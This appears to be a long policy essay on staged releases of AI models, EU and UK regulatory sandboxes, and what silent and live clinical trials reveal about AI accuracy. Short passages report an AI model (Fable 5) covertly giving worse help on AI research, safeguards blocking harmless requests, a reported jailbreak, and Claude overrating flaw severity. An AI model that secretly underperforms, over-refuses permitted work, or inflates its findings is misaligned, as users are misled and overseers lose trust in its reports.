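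In November, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
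|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or 12%, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compares the two sets of figures, treats VulnCheck's 217 as part of the 629. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws.

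The choice of count affects the trend most. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in September and took this as evidence that repairs had stalled. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's September review, noted that the dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed another 208 by November. The patched share has also doubled since May, when Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

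Even at about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that remain. Some of these do not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, and when the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 such reports, they found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six described minor ones. In September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws as serious. Maintainers still have to spend time reading a report to discover that it is wrong.

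The ledger also leaves out what partners fix in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than VulnCheck counted in the whole ledger. In three weeks, business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with the help of Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code. The head start therefore seems to have helped organisations with their own security staff much more than it helped volunteers.

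More finders cannot solve that problem, so Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. AI has not written the repairs reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six difficult flaws. Their patches often blocked only some of the possible attacks or changed how the program behaved. The researchers recommend close supervision by engineers who know the code.

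None of these counts has a baseline. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. Telling which would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Mythos, and how quickly.

### Who gets in

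Early access can give the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. Several of Glasswing's first partners were already among the world's largest companies. When Anthropic expanded the scheme, it looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the public, but small software companies will rarely qualify.

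Anthropic can reply that a flaw in widely used software harms the people who rely on it, so everyone gains when the owner fixes it. This argument holds for security work, but Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can also help a partner with other work, such as ordinary programming, where the argument is weaker.

The commercial side of limited release is clearer with Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened only to selected users in October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its general index that month (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), while most customers could not use it for any purpose. With Glasswing, outsiders can at least compare the choice of users with a stated security aim and check the results against a public ledger. Without that kind of evidence, they can't easily tell whether a limited release is a safety trial or a way to ration scarce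 computing power or reward good customers.

A developer may also use safety restrictions to hold back its rivals. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the restriction visible, so Fable now refuses openly or tells the user that a weaker model is answering. *Behold Mythos!* still objects to the restriction, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing applications.

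*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. The board could choose people with a wider range of uses in mind. It would also protect auditors, who might otherwise keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. It would need to know enough about the technology to judge applicants and work fast enough to keep up with releases a few months apart.

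In June 2026 the US government chose some of the early users itself. It approved the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. But governments have their own interests, and only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at first, although Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to partners, including some suppliers of essential services, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

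### What selected users miss

People chosen for their expertise use a model differently from the public. Suppose a fault appears only in work that one organisation in 1,000 does. If 200 organisations are picked at random, there is an 18% chance that at least one does that work (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If all 200 were chosen to look for security flaws, the chance may be close to zero.

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way around them, and developers protested against the hidden limits on AI research. Complaints about the biology questions followed in July. The Mythos partners had little chance of finding any of these problems, because their version did not have Fable's safeguards.

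Supporters of staged release can answer that the first group does not have to resemble the public if later groups do. After the security experts, a developer could give the model to a few thousand randomly chosen ordinary customers before releasing it to everyone. For Fable 5, this step would probably have revealed how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, but it would have been less likely to reveal the jailbreak, since few ordinary customers try to find one.

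### Rivals and published weights

Restricting a model gains time only while nobody else offers something similar. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Its own cheaper models caught up sooner. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which the company had released in September only to vetted partners. Opus 5.5 is sold to the general public with its safeguards on.

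A short lead can still be useful. A bank that fixes its most serious flaws in two months benefits even if a rival model appears in the third. But the first users should choose their work to fit the length of the lead. Four years of repairs cannot be finished in 6 to 12 months, so the first users would do best to begin with the flaws that attackers could exploit most easily and that affect the most people. The limited time is also a reason to check severity ratings before sending out thousands of reports.

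OpenAI could have held back the next size of GPT-2 at any step, but it could not have withdrawn a size it had already released, because nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to withdraw Fable 5. Staging by size made sense only because people's use of the smaller models gave some indication of how they would use the larger ones.

A leak can also make a staged release fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. A developer that wants to learn from a limited release therefore has to protect the weights throughout that release and give early users access through its own computers instead of sending them copies.

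## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the test and reports on the results, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has passed its tests, and Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos. The authority also examines whether companies can understand its rules, what the rules cost to follow and whether they prevent the harms lawmakers had in mind.

Evidence about how well a product works may be no help in judging the rule it is tested under, because a product can fail under a sensible rule or work well even when its maker struggles to comply with a bad one.

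### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so the start-up must meet requirements including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It wants to check whether its rankings disadvantage ethnic minorities, which it can't do without data on applicants' ethnic origin. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that EU law lets companies use such data to detect bias only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The start-up does not know whether its check qualifies.

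Joining a sandbox is voluntary. Companies apply to the national authority, which must decide within three months under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The European Commission has also adopted more detailed rules. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, authorities should consider a project's novelty, maturity and public benefit, the legal or practical difficulty it raises, and how much others in the sector could learn from it. A rejected company may have the right to appeal.

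Small companies with an office or branch in the EU get priority if they meet the criteria. They pay nothing unless the authority incurs exceptional costs, while larger companies may have to pay the cost of the service.

The start-up has a good chance of getting into the sandbox, because every maker of hiring software faces the same question about ethnic data. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, a report on a German trial run, recommends choosing companies with a legal question that matters to others in the market and is too hard to settle by consulting a lawyer, rather than companies that only want general advice.

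The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. Data protection authorities take part if the project uses personal data, as this one does. Suppose the plan lasts six months. For two months the software ranks old applications at one employer, and for the other four, recruiters there use its rankings for some live vacancies. Since the 2026 amendments, the sandbox plan includes the details of such real-world testing, instead of a separate document.

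The AI Act's definition of a sandbox plan does not mention an exit criterion, so the start-up and the authority would do well to add one. In this case, the criterion could be that equally qualified applicants from minority groups reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as everyone else. Without such a figure, the two sides could look at the same result in month six and disagree about whether the software had passed.

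During the test, the authority offers guidance and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company must reduce any significant risk. If it cannot do so effectively, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, according to the amended text of *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* on ai-act-law.eu.

A company that joins a sandbox remains liable for harm its software causes. If the software wrongly rejects applicants, they can still seek compensation under ordinary law. But the authority may not fine the company for breaching the AI Act if it kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith. The company is also protected from fines under data protection law, but only if the data protection authority actively helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance.

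At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what happened and what both sides learned. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed.

### What the exit report is worth in law

A company with an exit report from a sandbox still has to demonstrate that it complies with the law. Europalov quotes the Commission's statement that leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the system and does not create a "presumption of conformity". Under EU product law, this presumption applies to companies that follow certain official standards, and it means that authorities assume they have met the matching legal requirements unless somebody shows otherwise.

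Inspectors and the independent bodies that certify products must take the report "positively into account" as evidence and speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent". Neither phrase specifies a number of days or a check that they may skip.

How much a sandbox report helps a start-up depends on its product. Makers of hiring software normally check for themselves whether it meets the legal requirements, so a report would help them mainly if an inspector questioned the product later. Makers of AI medical devices usually need a certificate from an outside body, and a report that shortens the wait could help them more.

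The start-up could wait nine months for its sandbox report, with three months for a decision on its application and six for the test. By the earlier calculation, a product that becomes obsolete in five months can be delayed by little more than two, and a company could use up that time before the authority answered its application. However, not all of the wait is delay, since the company can keep developing the product while it waits.

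### The EU's timetable

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In August 2025 only Spain had one, according to a count by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, which Marcelin cites. Five states were setting one up, four had announced plans to, and 16 had not disclosed their plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported that only one sandbox was running when lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline.

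A law passed in July moved the deadline for states to provide a regulatory sandbox to 2 August 2027. States can meet the obligation jointly, or by taking part in an existing sandbox that gives their companies equivalent coverage. They may also add regional and local sandboxes.

The same law lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, open a sandbox at EU level, but does not require it to. The sandbox would cover many of the systems the Office supervises, such as chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI features in the largest online platforms and search engines. Small companies and those that have just outgrown that category would get priority, although most of the systems the Office supervises come from much larger firms.

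The Commission adopted its detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, which leaves national authorities less than nine months to turn them into a working scheme. Many could have started from the draft, which the Commission published almost a year earlier. The Commission also encourages authorities to run pilot projects before their governments formally appoint them.

Under the new rules, authorities should use common templates and depart from them only where a project makes this strictly necessary. The German report, by contrast, recommends comparable procedures but warns against strictly uniform ones, because companies that join voluntarily may leave if they face bureaucratic requirements that do not fit their case. Uniform reports are easier to compare and to recognise abroad, but a form designed for a medical device will fit hiring software badly.

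In December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation about sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation calls on governments to set clear conditions for entry, liability, confidentiality and the route to market after a test. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

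The recommendation is not binding. Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that its proposal was for areas that EU sandbox legislation does not yet cover, so the recommendation does not change Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act. Separate articles of the Act also allow companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox.

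### Evidence about products and evidence about rules

The hiring software shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. Here are four things that the start-up and the authority might find:

| Finding | About the product | About the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The software shortlists 30% of majority applicants and 21% of equally qualified minority applicants | It needs correcting | Little, except that a check using ethnic data can expose the problem |
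| The two sides need six weeks to agree whether the start-up may use ethnic data | Nothing | The rule is unclear, at least for hiring |
| Preparing the legal documents takes 200 hours | Nothing about how well it works | What the rule costs one company, which may be unusually slow or careful |
| No applicant complains | Little, since applicants rarely know how software ranked them | Nothing |

A single product is often enough to show that a rule is unclear. Authorities need to compare many companies, preferably including some that follow a different rule, to learn how many have the same trouble and whether a different rule would work better.

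The German pilot produced evidence only about rules. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and energy, began the project in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. Two medical-device companies took part for about five months. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use, so the project included no technical testing. The exit reports contained recommendations and a roadmap for each company.

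The trial failed as a trial of two products because no testing took place, but the organisers learned that the main difficulty was the overlap between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law. They also learned to check for lawful test data before admitting anyone. The lack of this check delayed two small projects by a few months. If the problem had emerged after a national sandbox opened, it could have delayed every company in the first intake.

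The report recommends that companies bring software that people can test but that its makers can still change. These aims conflict because redesigning a product to fit the law is cheap early in development, when there is little to measure, and expensive once the product is finished and good measurements are possible. The report suggests that a company could enter the sandbox more than once, with a legal review at the start and a technical check shortly before the product is ready for use. This seems sensible for complex products, although each visit takes a place that another company could have had.

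Spain went further, opening a sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December of that year, the Spanish authority, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the AI Act. The guidelines can help companies that never entered the sandbox, but they again explain how to follow the rules and do not show that the sandbox made the 12 systems more accurate or safer.

Twelve companies is also a small sample. If one of the 12 found a requirement unworkable, the true share among all companies could be anywhere from 0.2% to 38% (95% confidence interval). Even that range assumes the companies were chosen at random, but Spain's participants volunteered.

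Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. It picked products that raised problems for existing device rules. These are four from the first phase:

| Product | What it does | Problem for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lenus Stratify | Predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse | How much explanation a clinician needs |
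| Philips' reporting tool | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | How to detect findings that the AI has invented or left out |
| Automedica's SmartGuideline | Answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines | Whether tying answers to approved text prevents invented advice |
| Newton's Tree's monitoring service | Watches other AI tools at work in hospitals | How to notice that a tool has become less accurate after its sale |

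A single test can provide both kinds of evidence here. If radiologists count the invented findings in 500 of the Philips tool's summaries, the error rate describes only that tool. But if the exercise also produces a reliable way to count such errors, the regulator can require every company that sells similar software to use it. The monitoring service is the most directly relevant to the rules, because a regulator that can quickly detect a decline in a product's performance has less need to settle every doubt before the product goes on sale.

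### Money raised in the UK financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has run a regulatory sandbox the longest. It opened the sandbox in 2016 to let firms try new products on a limited number of real customers. In the first year it accepted 50 of 146 applicants.

Marcelin notes that, according to studies, financial sandboxes reduce legal uncertainty and raise investment. The best-known study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), used the different dates at which firms entered the FCA's sandbox to compare their funding before and after entry with that of firms that had not entered over the same period. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital increased by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

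Simply comparing admitted firms with rejected ones would have revealed very little about the sandbox's effect. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 30 are strong, with a 60% chance of finding investors, and 70 are weak, with a 20% chance. The regulator admits 20 strong firms and 10 weak ones. Even if the sandbox does nothing, about 47% of the admitted firms will raise money, compared with 26% of the rejected ones.

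Comparing each firm with its own past controls for fixed differences between firms, such as an able founder, but not for differences in timing. The FCA asks whether a firm is ready to test its product, and a firm that is ready to test is probably also ready to look for investors. Some of the rise might therefore have come without the sandbox. Choosing among qualified applicants by lottery would show how much of the rise the sandbox caused, and a scheme with more good applicants than places could easily do this.

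Even if the sandbox caused the whole 15%, that would not show that customers got better products. Investors may have learned that the product works, or they may simply have trusted a firm that the regulator had examined. Cornelli and colleagues found evidence that investors had better information and that firms faced lower regulatory costs, both of which are useful to firms. To assess the effect on customers, the FCA would need to measure things such as complaints, losses and prices.

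The FCA has since added two schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox offers firms computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system in the market, and its first participants included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. This split resembles the German suggestion of separate sandbox visits for young and mature products. Live testing also gives better evidence of performance, because customers and staff react to the system.

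### Learning before writing rules

The main argument for sandboxes is that they let regulators learn about a technology before writing rules for it. A rule written from theory may require something no company can do, or miss the way a product causes harm. Collingridge's dilemma applies to laws as well as to technologies, because changing a rule is expensive once thousands of companies have built their procedures around it. A sandbox lets the authority test its interpretation of a rule on a dozen companies first.

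Companies can benefit too. Those in the German pilot mainly wanted to know what regulators expected of them. If the hiring start-up learns in its second month that recruiters must be able to override a ranking, it can add a button before it sells the software to 50 employers, instead of having to change 50 installations and retrain the staff afterwards. Marcelin also lists safer products for consumers as a benefit, and cites an OECD report that found sandboxes may help authorities talk to companies that are new to a market.

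The argument only partly fits the EU, because lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the sandboxes meant to inform it existed. When they amended the Act in 2026, they could draw on one working sandbox and a few pilots. What authorities learn from sandboxes can still improve guidance, technical standards and later amendments. But a sandbox that opens on the deadline of 2 August 2027 will not have to submit its first annual report until a year later.

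Lessons from a sandbox also have to reach someone with the power to change the rules. The German report notes that the authorities running sandboxes often sit at a lower level of government than the legislators, who for the AI Act are in Brussels. The report could not determine how well the Act's various channels for reporting back will work. A government that wants to learn from its sandbox could promise to respond publicly within six months to each change the sandbox recommends.

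### Who enters and who hears the results

Companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than average, since a firm that knows its product breaks the law has little reason to show it to the regulator. The selection criteria narrow the group further, towards small firms with novel products and difficult legal questions. Regulators can learn about hard cases from these firms, but not much about how well ordinary companies comply. The German report adds that authorities may also need larger, more experienced companies if they want to learn about the rules.

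Sandbox places are also scarce. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's first intake, they could take 324 systems at a time. Marcelin cites a World Bank report on financial sandboxes which warned that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. An authority with ten AI specialists has to decide whether five of them should spend half a year with 12 companies or inspect products already on sale. The sandbox is the better use of their time only if what they learn reaches many more than 12 companies.

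Confidentiality rules make that harder. An EU authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. If nine of 12 tests go well and only those nine companies agree to publish, outsiders will see a perfect record. Authorities must also publish their annual reports, or extracts from them, online. These reports cover incidents and lessons, which should correct some of this bias, but a yearly overview will rarely contain the detail another company needs to avoid the same mistake.

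Companies have good reason to want secrecy, since participants may have to disclose technical data and business plans. The pilot's organisers found that confidentiality was a particular concern, and recommended attaching a publishable summary to each exit report. Requiring participants to agree to this summary before entry would probably deter a few applicants, but it seems a fair exchange for free help from public officials.

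Even without bribery, close cooperation can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials who have advised the hiring start-up for six months will know its staff, sympathise with its problems and perhaps see the product as partly their own success. If they later inspect the software, finding that it breaks the law would reflect badly on their advice. Companies may also describe the technology in ways that favour their own methods, and an authority with few specialists may have no one to contradict them.

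The Commission's rules address part of this risk. Independent certifiers may take part in a sandbox only if this does not compromise their duties. An independent body may evaluate the sandboxes, but this is optional. A simple extra precaution would be to have different staff advise a company and inspect its product. Small countries might find this difficult, which is one reason for them to share a sandbox with a neighbour.

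Regulatory capture can also favour one company over another. If an authority learns from a start-up how to measure bias cheaply, it may use that method when advising a rival. Keeping the method secret would protect the start-up, but the rival would then have to solve the same problem alone. The German report did not settle whether authorities should share such methods, or how to choose participants without distorting competition.

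Differences between countries create another weakness. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, and that companies could engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by choosing the authority that suits them best. Article 58 increases this incentive because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect everywhere in the EU. The common selection criteria and templates of November 2026 should reduce differences in the formal rules, but they cannot ensure that staff at every authority are equally demanding.

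### Waiving the rules

Critics also suspect that sandboxes are deregulation under another name. Whether they are right depends on what companies are allowed to do in a sandbox. The AI Act's sandboxes protect companies from fines if they follow the plan and the guidance, but they must still work towards meeting the Act's requirements. The Council's recommendation of December 2026 goes further in principle, because the sandboxes it describes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and thinks it could support a shared European culture of innovation.

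In the United States, the SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a sandbox whose purpose is to grant exemptions from federal rules. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a rule for its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would limit them. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to a total of ten.

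Cruz argued that old rules hold back useful products and that a sandbox would not be a free pass. The first point is often true. For example, a rule requiring a paper signature at each step may protect nobody once software keeps a reliable record. Opponents such as the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would let companies escape safety rules while the public bore the risk. This concern is also serious, because people affected by a waived rule may not know about the waiver and have not agreed to the risk.

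Supporters and critics of regulatory sandboxes could agree on more if sandboxes had to produce evidence about the rules they waive. Suppose a regulation requires a person to review every loan that software refuses, and 40 lenders ask for a waiver. The regulator could pick 20 at random, waive the rule for them and keep it for the rest. It would decide in advance to restore the rule if wrongful refusals rose by more than, say, one in 1,000 applications. After a year, it would know roughly how many wrongful refusals the reviews prevent and how much the reviews cost, and could then change the rule for everybody or leave it in place.

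A waiver granted to a single company on request provides no comparison group. If nothing goes wrong, the rule may have been unnecessary, or the company may have been unusually careful because it was under observation. A ten-year waiver also outlasts most AI products. Legislators should judge a waiver of that length, with no comparison group, as a change in the law for one company.

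## What trials show about accuracy and reliability

OpenAI's argument for learning from release starts from the claim that live use exposes faults that tests on stored cases miss. Supporters of phased testing accept this claim too, and published trials mostly support it. But a better offline test would have caught some of those faults, and a live trial can miss serious faults if nobody looks for them.

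### Why live results differ

The cases a system meets in use may differ from those in its test set. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that data from a silent trial reflect the real mix of cases, the variation in how staff take images and the surrounding workflow, while stored data may lack any of these. The usual cautionary example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted it widely, but outside researchers reported in 2021 that it did poorly at identifying the patients who would develop the condition. *RISED* (2026), which proposes a set of checks before deployment, treats this as the standard case of testing that missed real-world failures. Epic has since revised the model.

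The inputs can also be worse than in the test. In a French trial of surveillance software, some cameras used mobile connections that were sometimes too slow for the software to work properly.

Users may ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one, which neither an offline test nor a silent trial can show.

Finally, the condition the system looks for may be much rarer in use than in the test set. Most alarms can then be false even if the system works as well as it did in testing.

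### What rarity does to an alarm

Suppose the insurer's tool also flags claims that may be fraudulent. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of honest claims unflagged (its specificity). The developers test it on a set of 1,000 claims, 20% of which are fraudulent so that there are enough fraudulent claims to measure. In the insurer's ordinary work, only 2% of claims are fraudulent.

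| Per 1,000 claims | Test set, 20% fraudulent | Ordinary work, 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |

The tool handles 90% of all claims correctly in both columns. Its AUC would also be the same, because AUC depends on how the tool ranks fraudulent claims against honest ones, not on how many there are of each. But in ordinary work, more than five out of six investigations would find no fraud. For 69% of its flags to still be right, the tool could wrongly flag only 8 of the 980 honest claims, a specificity of about 99.2%.

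An insurer that knows how common fraud is can do this calculation before any live trial. If it doesn't know, it can estimate the figure from a silent trial, provided it also investigates a sample of the claims the tool did not flag.

### Silent trials in medicine

Researchers have paid less attention to silent trials than to developing algorithms or testing them in patient care, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. Campanella and colleagues report that the review identified 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. They believe theirs was the only one to test a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

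These trials varied in quality. Lana Tikhomirov, who worked on the review, said in MedBound Times' *Calls for Global Guidelines for Safer AI Use in Medicine* that some used measures with no clinical value and others "looked at the bare minimum". The total of 75 therefore shows that silent trials have spread, but not how often they find a drop in accuracy.

Evidence from live use is even scarcer for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmark datasets, 38 on simulations and 30 on past patient data, but only 6 pilot deployments.

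In one well-documented silent trial, the AUC of an infant kidney model fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, a separate team ran it on 523 scans from 150 new patients. The model marked every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

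Adjusting for changes in patients' ages and in which kidney was affected made almost no difference. *The silent trial* reports that the main problem was the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new scans were PNG files.

| Change the researchers made | AUC on the same 523 scans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Give the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 |
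| Save the scans as JPEG files | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.85 |

The last two figures may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers found the repair by trying changes on these same scans. They then added the scans to the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on 711 more scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, which is better evidence that the repair worked.

Even the repaired model would have raised mostly false alarms. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed a blocked kidney. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model would have flagged about 365 scans, of which about 73, or one in five, showed a blockage. It would have correctly cleared about 343 scans and missed about two blocked kidneys. The model could still be useful, because children with swollen kidneys otherwise face repeated scans for years, and some have painful tests that expose them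 to radiation.

The hospital could have found the file-format fault without a live trial by spending an afternoon running the model on 50 recent scans taken straight from its system. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) recommends a larger version of this check, running the same packaged model on the archives of several hospitals so that differences in equipment, procedures and patients show up before the silent trial begins. The platform's developers still require the silent trial because results on live patients can differ sharply from results on old records. In their experience, though, the model itself rarely held a project back. More often, hospitals lacked the systems to deploy, monitor and correct it.

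A model's live results can match its earlier tests. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless, so that officials can offer help with rent in time. In September 2022 it produced a list of 100 people at risk, while officials continued to choose recipients in the usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, in line with the roughly 20% the researchers had expected from earlier tests.

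The sample was only a hundred people, so the result is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 31%. The existing scheme also gave rent assistance to 12 people on the list, which may have kept some of them out of homelessness and made the model look less accurate than it was. This problem affects any silent trial in which staff act on the same risk that the model predicts.

### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

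When people can act on an AI system's advice, a trial can also measure how they respond to it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version, introduced in February 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

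The second version runs in the background. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, and the clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. At first it gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, and an offline accuracy test would probably have counted those warnings as successes. But filling every gap would have changed the clinics' normal practice too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

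Penda then gave the tool to half its clinicians. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. But when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

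A later randomised trial focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool |
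|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The unadjusted failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic, the unadjusted comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

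The adjusted result was not statistically significant and was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to have written down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not measurably change, and neither did diagnosis of high blood pressure. Clinicians with the tool identified slightly fewer patients at risk of diabetes.

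Part of the explanation may be that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. An offline test would have recorded the 92% figure, which is weak evidence of what happened to the patients.

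Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who credits the tool with helping her notice a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A few such cases among thousands of coughs and fevers could matter a great deal to the families but be too few to noticeably change the overall failure rate.

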